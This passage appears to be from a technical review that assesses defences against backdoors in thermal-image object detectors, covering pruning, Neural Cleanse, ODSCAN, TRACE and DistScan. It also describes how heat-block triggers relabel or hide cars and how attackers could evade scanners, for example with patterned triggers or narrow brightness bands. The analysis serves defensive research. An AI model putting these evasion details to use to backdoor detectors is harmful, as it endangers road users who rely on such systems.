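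| 19–24 | 50% | 78.1% | 81.1% | 95.57% | 27.0% | 38.2% | 19.27% |
| 19–24 | 80% | 74.8% | 75.3% | 95.47% | 24.7% | 36.8% | 29.42% |
| 19–24 | 95% | 74.4% | 74.5% | 95.42% | 22.7% | 33.9% | 13.28% |
| 17–24 | 50% | 26.2% | 42.7% | 63.33% | 23.7% | 34.8% | 65.44% |
| 17–24 | 80% | 10.0% | 14.9% | 0.00% | 21.3% | 34.5% | 19.65% |
| 17–24 | 95% | 1.5% | 0.1% | 0.00% | 24.9% | 29.4% | 14.14% |

Removing 95% of the neurons in layers 19 to 24 left the attack's success rate at 95.42%. Removing half of the neurons in layers 17 to 24 cut the success rate to 63.33%, but it also lowered average precision for people to 26.2%. The zero in the last row is almost useless as evidence about the backdoor, because a detector with an average precision of 0.1% for cars finds hardly any cars for the trigger to hide.

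YOLOv5's layout probably explains the sudden change. In the standard version, layer 17 produces the features for the fine grid, which detects small objects, while layers 20 and 23 produce those for the middle and coarse grids. Pruning from layer 19 onwards therefore leaves the fine grid's features untouched. Since removing 95% of the later neurons lowered scores by only 4 points for people and 7 for cars, the fine grid was probably producing most of the detections. If so, six of the nine settings missed the part of the network that mattered most, and the other three damaged features that all three grids depend on.

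Yin and colleagues also don't appear to explain how they chose which neurons to remove. The work they cite for plain pruning is a defence against adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to fool an untampered model. Unless they removed neurons that stay inactive on clean images, their test provides little evidence about whether such neurons hold the backdoor.

### Was the fine-tuning at fault?

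Fine-pruning brought the attack's success rate below 30% in eight of the nine settings, but no detector kept an average precision above 27% for people or 39% for cars. Yin and colleagues conclude that neither pruning method weakens the backdoor without also harming normal detection.

The fine-pruning figures look wrong, though. A lightly pruned detector's score for people fell from 77.3% to 19.3% after fine-tuning on clean data, which should normally keep accuracy steady or improve it. Another detector, which scored only 1.5% after pruning, rose to 24.9%. All nine detectors finished between 19% and 27% for people, regardless of their scores before fine-tuning, as if fine-tuning had erased most of what they had learned and then stopped early.

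Too high a learning rate could cause this by changing the weights too much at each training step. A very small set of clean images or a mistake in preparing the labels could also cause it. Yin and colleagues give a learning rate for the original training but don't appear to give one for fine-tuning. A simple control would be to fine-tune an unpoisoned detector in the same way. If its accuracy also collapsed, the cause would be the fine-tuning procedure rather than the backdoor.

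Dunnett and colleagues ran a more careful test on visible-light detectors of traffic signs. They fine-tuned backdoored models on 50 or 100 clean images, repeating each setting ten times with a new random set of images. They tried both ordinary fine-tuning and sharpness-aware minimisation, a variant that favours weights that still perform well after small changes. Before fine-tuning, the disappearance version of BadDet+ hid 84% to 98% of signs in digital tests. Afterwards, it still hid more than 40% in most cases.

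In the misclassification tests, the older attack that only poisons data generally survived fine-tuning better than the newer one. That isn't encouraging for thermal detectors, since the heat attacks also rely on poisoned data alone. But 50 or 100 images are very few for fine-tuning, and a buyer with several thousand trustworthy thermal images might be much better able to remove a backdoor. Nobody appears to have published a sound test of this.

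### Working backwards to the trigger

Neural Cleanse tries to reconstruct a trigger from the model's behaviour. For each class, it searches for a small patch that makes the model assign that class to clean images. The patched image is

x′ = (1 − m) · x + m · Δ

where x is the clean image, Δ is the pattern on the patch, and m is a mask that runs from 0 (image unchanged) to 1 (image covered). The search minimises the classification error for the chosen class plus a penalty on the mask's size. An ordinary model usually needs a large patch before it calls everything a person. If a backdoor links a small block to "person", a much smaller patch is enough.

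The method then compares the mask sizes of all the classes:

anomaly index = |mask size − median mask size| / (1.4826 × MAD)

MAD is the median absolute deviation, the typical distance of a mask's size from the median. The test flags a class if its mask is smaller than the median and has an index above 2. For example, if the median were 100 pixels and the MAD were 20, a 60-pixel mask would have an index of 1.35 and pass, while a 30-pixel mask would have an index of 2.36 and be flagged.

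In the heat study, the index for cars was 1.22 with the object-affecting backdoor and 1.77 with the range-affecting one. Both backdoors made the detector label cars as people, so the suspicious class should have been "person". Yin and colleagues present the index for "car" because cars were the objects under attack. No class reached the alarm level, so this choice doesn't reverse their conclusion.

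Neural Cleanse was also a poor match for these backdoors because it normally looks for a patch that works on objects of every class, while the heat triggers appeared only on or near cars whose labels changed. A grey block might make the detector label a car as a person but have no effect on a bus. A search for a patch that works on both could produce a large mask and fail to flag the backdoor. Searching only on cars would probably be a fairer test.

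Neural Cleanse is also a method for image classifiers, so Yin and colleagues adapted it by cropping objects out of the street images and labelling each one separately. A range-affecting trigger sits beside the car, and cropping to the car's bounding box removes that area. Neural Cleanse can then search for triggers only on the car itself, where the range-affecting trigger never controlled a label during training unless it happened to overlap the car.

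Cropping may not be the whole explanation, because Yin and colleagues say they also gave Neural Cleanse the original images. The range-affecting backdoor also had the higher index, though one would expect it to be lower if cropping were the main problem. But the gap between 1.22 and 1.77 may mean nothing, because there is only one model of each kind and no index for an unpoisoned detector.

### A search designed for detectors

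*ODSCAN* (Cheng, Shen and colleagues, 2024) adapted trigger reconstruction to object detectors. This is difficult because a scanner has many possibilities to search. SSD, a one-stage detector, produces 8,732 candidate boxes for a 300 × 300 pixel image, and a trigger might affect any of them, appear anywhere in the image and make the detector predict any class. When the researchers tried several older scanners on detectors, a scan took 50 hours on average.

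ODSCAN needs access to the model's weights and usually about 20 clean images per class. It narrows the search in stages:

1. It places random patches on or near objects and records which wrong classes gain the highest scores. It keeps the five most suspicious pairs, such as "car to person". Background counts as a class, so the pairs also cover disappearance.
2. For each pair, it adjusts a patch near the object to push all nearby boxes towards the wrong class.
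3. After a few steps, it concentrates on the boxes that respond most and refines the patch's shape and appearance.
4. It checks how often the finished patch works and how confident the detector's wrong answers are.

The last check is necessary because a search can also find patches that fool an untampered detector more than half the time.

Cheng and colleagues entered ODSCAN in TrojAI, a backdoor-scanning competition run by the US research agency IARPA. In round 13 it scored an AUROC of 0.926, compared with 0.763 for the runner-up, and took about seven minutes per model. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen backdoored model gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean one, so guessing gives 0.5.

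Other tests were much less favourable. *Detecting Backdoors in Object Detection via Pre-NMS Prediction Distribution Shift*, from August 2026, reports that in its main experiment, ODSCAN classified all 216 backdoored models as clean. Those backdoors affected every object in the scene, so there was no single victim class to find. Some used patterned triggers such as a chessboard, whereas ODSCAN looks for patches of one solid colour.

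Yin and colleagues' object-affecting trigger closely fits ODSCAN's assumptions because it is a plain grey block on the object, with one victim class and one wrong result. ODSCAN therefore seems a more promising test for this backdoor than Neural Cleanse. A temperature-switched trigger would be harder to find because the detector has learned to reject blocks of the wrong brightness. A search that starts from a black patch may give no sign that a white one would work. Starting from several shades of grey could help, and a thermal image has only one channel to search.

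Triggers that affect distant objects are harder to detect. ODSCAN saves time by searching only close to objects, because Cheng and colleagues observed that distant triggers rarely cause consistent errors. In the heat study, however, the strip changed labels up to 150 pixels away. ODSCAN might still find this trigger if the detector learned a rule about distance, since a strip close to a car should then work too. But if the detector learned to react only to a strip at the one position used in training, a search around cars elsewhere in the picture would miss it.

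In *Django*, Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2023) found that a trigger's effect varies between examples, although existing reconstruction methods assumed it was the same for all of them. They therefore gave the examples different weights when searching for the trigger. This might suit a range-affecting trigger, whose effect weakens towards the edge of its circle.

### Checking each image as it arrives

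A user who can't inspect a detector's weights can still test its input images for backdoor triggers. *Test-Time Backdoor Detection for Object Detection Models* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for this called TRACE, which needs only the detector's outputs and some publicly available pictures.

TRACE first blends the image with a series of backgrounds at 15% opacity. An ordinary object's confidence score changes with the background, since a car is more plausible on a road than in the sky, but an object created by a trigger keeps almost the same score. Stop signs and other objects with a standard appearance also have stable scores, so TRACE compares each suspicious object with reference pictures and ignores close matches.

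This can't reveal a disappearance trigger, because a missing object has no score. TRACE therefore also pastes a small picture of a stop sign at many places in the image. On a clean image, the detector recognises the sign almost anywhere. Near a hidden disappearance trigger, the sign's score drops sharply, but it recovers when the sign covers the trigger completely. The missing object may also reappear at that moment. The overall suspicion score is

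score = σ(variation with the pasted sign) − σ(variation across backgrounds)

where σ squeezes each number into the range from 0 to 1. A high score means that the image probably contains a trigger.

Zhang and colleagues tested 42 models backdoored with seven kinds of attack. On everyday photographs from COCO, the average AUROC was 0.90 for YOLOv5, 0.85 for Faster R-CNN and 0.82 for DETR. The only earlier method of this type designed for object detectors scored between 0.63 and 0.66.

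A detection method with an AUROC of 0.90 could still raise frequent false alarms on a video feed. It might, for example, catch 82% of triggered images while flagging 18% of clean ones, which at 25 frames a second would mean four or five false alarms every second. The recommended settings use 30 backgrounds and 50 rounds of pasted signs, which add roughly 80 runs of the object detector for each image. Checking an occasional frame would be more practical than checking every one.

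An attacker who knows about TRACE can also train a backdoor to avoid it. Zhang and colleagues describe TRACE as resistant to this because avoiding detection weakens the attack. That holds for misclassification attacks, whose success rate fell from 94.7% to 68.1% as TRACE's AUROC dropped from 0.93 to 0.61. Disappearance attacks are more worrying because, at one setting, they still succeeded 75.2% of the time while TRACE's AUROC was 0.58, barely better than guessing.

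Blending would change a heat trigger's brightness, which may control the backdoor. A block with a brightness of 192 ends up between 163 and 201 after blending, depending on the background. If the backdoor works only at 192 or above, many of these blends would switch it off, and the car's label would change with the background. TRACE would then measure the instability that its method assumes for normal objects. A white block would stay at 217 or above after blending, which would keep the backdoor active.

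The pasted-sign test may work better on range-affecting triggers. Covering the one strip that controls several cars should restore the correct labels on all of them, which is a large change to notice. But a small sign might cover only part of a tall strip and leave the backdoor active. A stop sign may also work poorly in a thermal image, where its red and white paint may look the same. The test would first need an object that thermal detectors recognise equally well everywhere in the image.

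### Counting the detector's first guesses

A backdoor may also leave signs in a detector's output on clean images, even though the final boxes look normal. DistScan (August 2026) examines a detector's predictions before non-maximum suppression removes the duplicates. Without a backdoor, the mix of classes in these predictions roughly matches the mix in the training data, and backdoor training disturbs this match.

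DistScan runs the detector on clean images, discards guesses with a confidence below 0.0005, and counts the rest by class. It uses whole images for YOLOv5 and crops of single objects for Faster R-CNN, because each matches what that detector's classifier sees in training. It then compares P, the share of guesses in each class, with R, the share of training labels in each class:

difference = ½ Σ P log(P/M) + ½ Σ R log(R/M)

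where M is the average of P and R. The difference is 0 when the two sets of shares are identical. Above a chosen threshold, DistScan reports a backdoor.

The main experiment covered 288 YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN models, 72 of them clean, and DistScan classified 96.99% correctly on average. This figure is inflated because the threshold was chosen to maximize accuracy on those same models. The experiment also included only backdoors strong enough to push mAP on triggered images below 5%. AUROC, which doesn't depend on a threshold, ranged from 0.91 to 1.00.

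Results from 360 further models are more relevant to the heat study's object-affecting attack, because some of their triggers act on single objects. The mean AUROC on these models was 0.87, compared with 0.58 for ODSCAN and 0.73 for the method in *Towards Robust Object Detection* (Zhang, Liang and Li, 2024). That method looks for disagreement between the two stages of a detector such as Faster R-CNN, so it can't check the single-stage YOLO detectors that the heat triggers fooled most reliably.

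DistScan is attractive for thermal detectors because it doesn't need to know the trigger's temperature, size or position. In its visible-light tests, misclassification backdoors raised the share of predictions for the attacker's chosen class. The heat study's low-contrast and very small triggers probably made detectors report too many people on clean images, and DistScan might well detect that excess. A black trigger barely affected clean accuracy, so it could leave a much fainter sign. If so, DistScan would be best at finding backdoors that already raise suspicion in an ordinary accuracy test. It could still reveal weak predictions that an accuracy test misses, because it uses a very low confidence cut-off.

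DistScan also needs the true class counts of the training data, but a victim of data poisoning would count the false labels. Suppose a training set has 50,000 cars and 30,000 people, and the attacker relabels 10,000 of the cars as people. The victim would count 40,000 of each. A backdoored detector that behaves well on clean images would then seem to report too few people, while one that wrongly reports extra people would look closer to normal. A count from a trusted source would avoid this.

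### Checking the data, the scene and the temperature

None of these studies tests whether recording a dataset's origin, adding a second sensor or testing at a range of temperatures would stop a heat backdoor. How the attacks work gives some idea of what each could do.

A digital signature or checksum can show that nobody has changed a dataset since its supplier released it, but it offers no protection if the supplier added the grey blocks and false labels. Colour images of the same scenes could help to catch such tampering. The University of Tokyo dataset that Yin and colleagues used includes colour images, so an inspector could run a trusted visible-light detector on them and look for cars labelled as people in the thermal images. For this check to work, the two cameras would need to share nearly the same view.

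The same comparison could run after deployment. A heated sign that fools the thermal detector may look ordinary to a colour camera, and a separately trained visible-light detector should still report the car. The check would help least in darkness, which is a main reason to use a thermal camera. Radar or LiDAR could confirm that something is there, but might not show whether it is a car.

Testing across temperatures looks especially practical because a plain heat trigger has few properties to vary. A buyer could paste grey blocks onto cars in clean thermal images at 16 brightnesses, three sizes and five positions, for 240 combinations. Trying each on 100 images takes 24,000 runs of the detector, which a modern graphics card could finish in minutes. With the brightnesses spaced 16 levels apart, four would fall within each of the heat study's temperature bands, where triggers succeeded on at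 least 90% of cars. An untampered detector should not show a jump in errors at particular brightnesses.

Testing for range-affecting triggers would take longer because the strip could be anywhere in the image. Moving it across a 640 × 512 pixel image in steps of about 50 pixels gives roughly 130 positions, each of which would need testing at every brightness and height. Testing only plain shapes would still miss a patterned trigger, and an attacker who expected the test could choose a brightness range narrow enough to fall between the tested levels.
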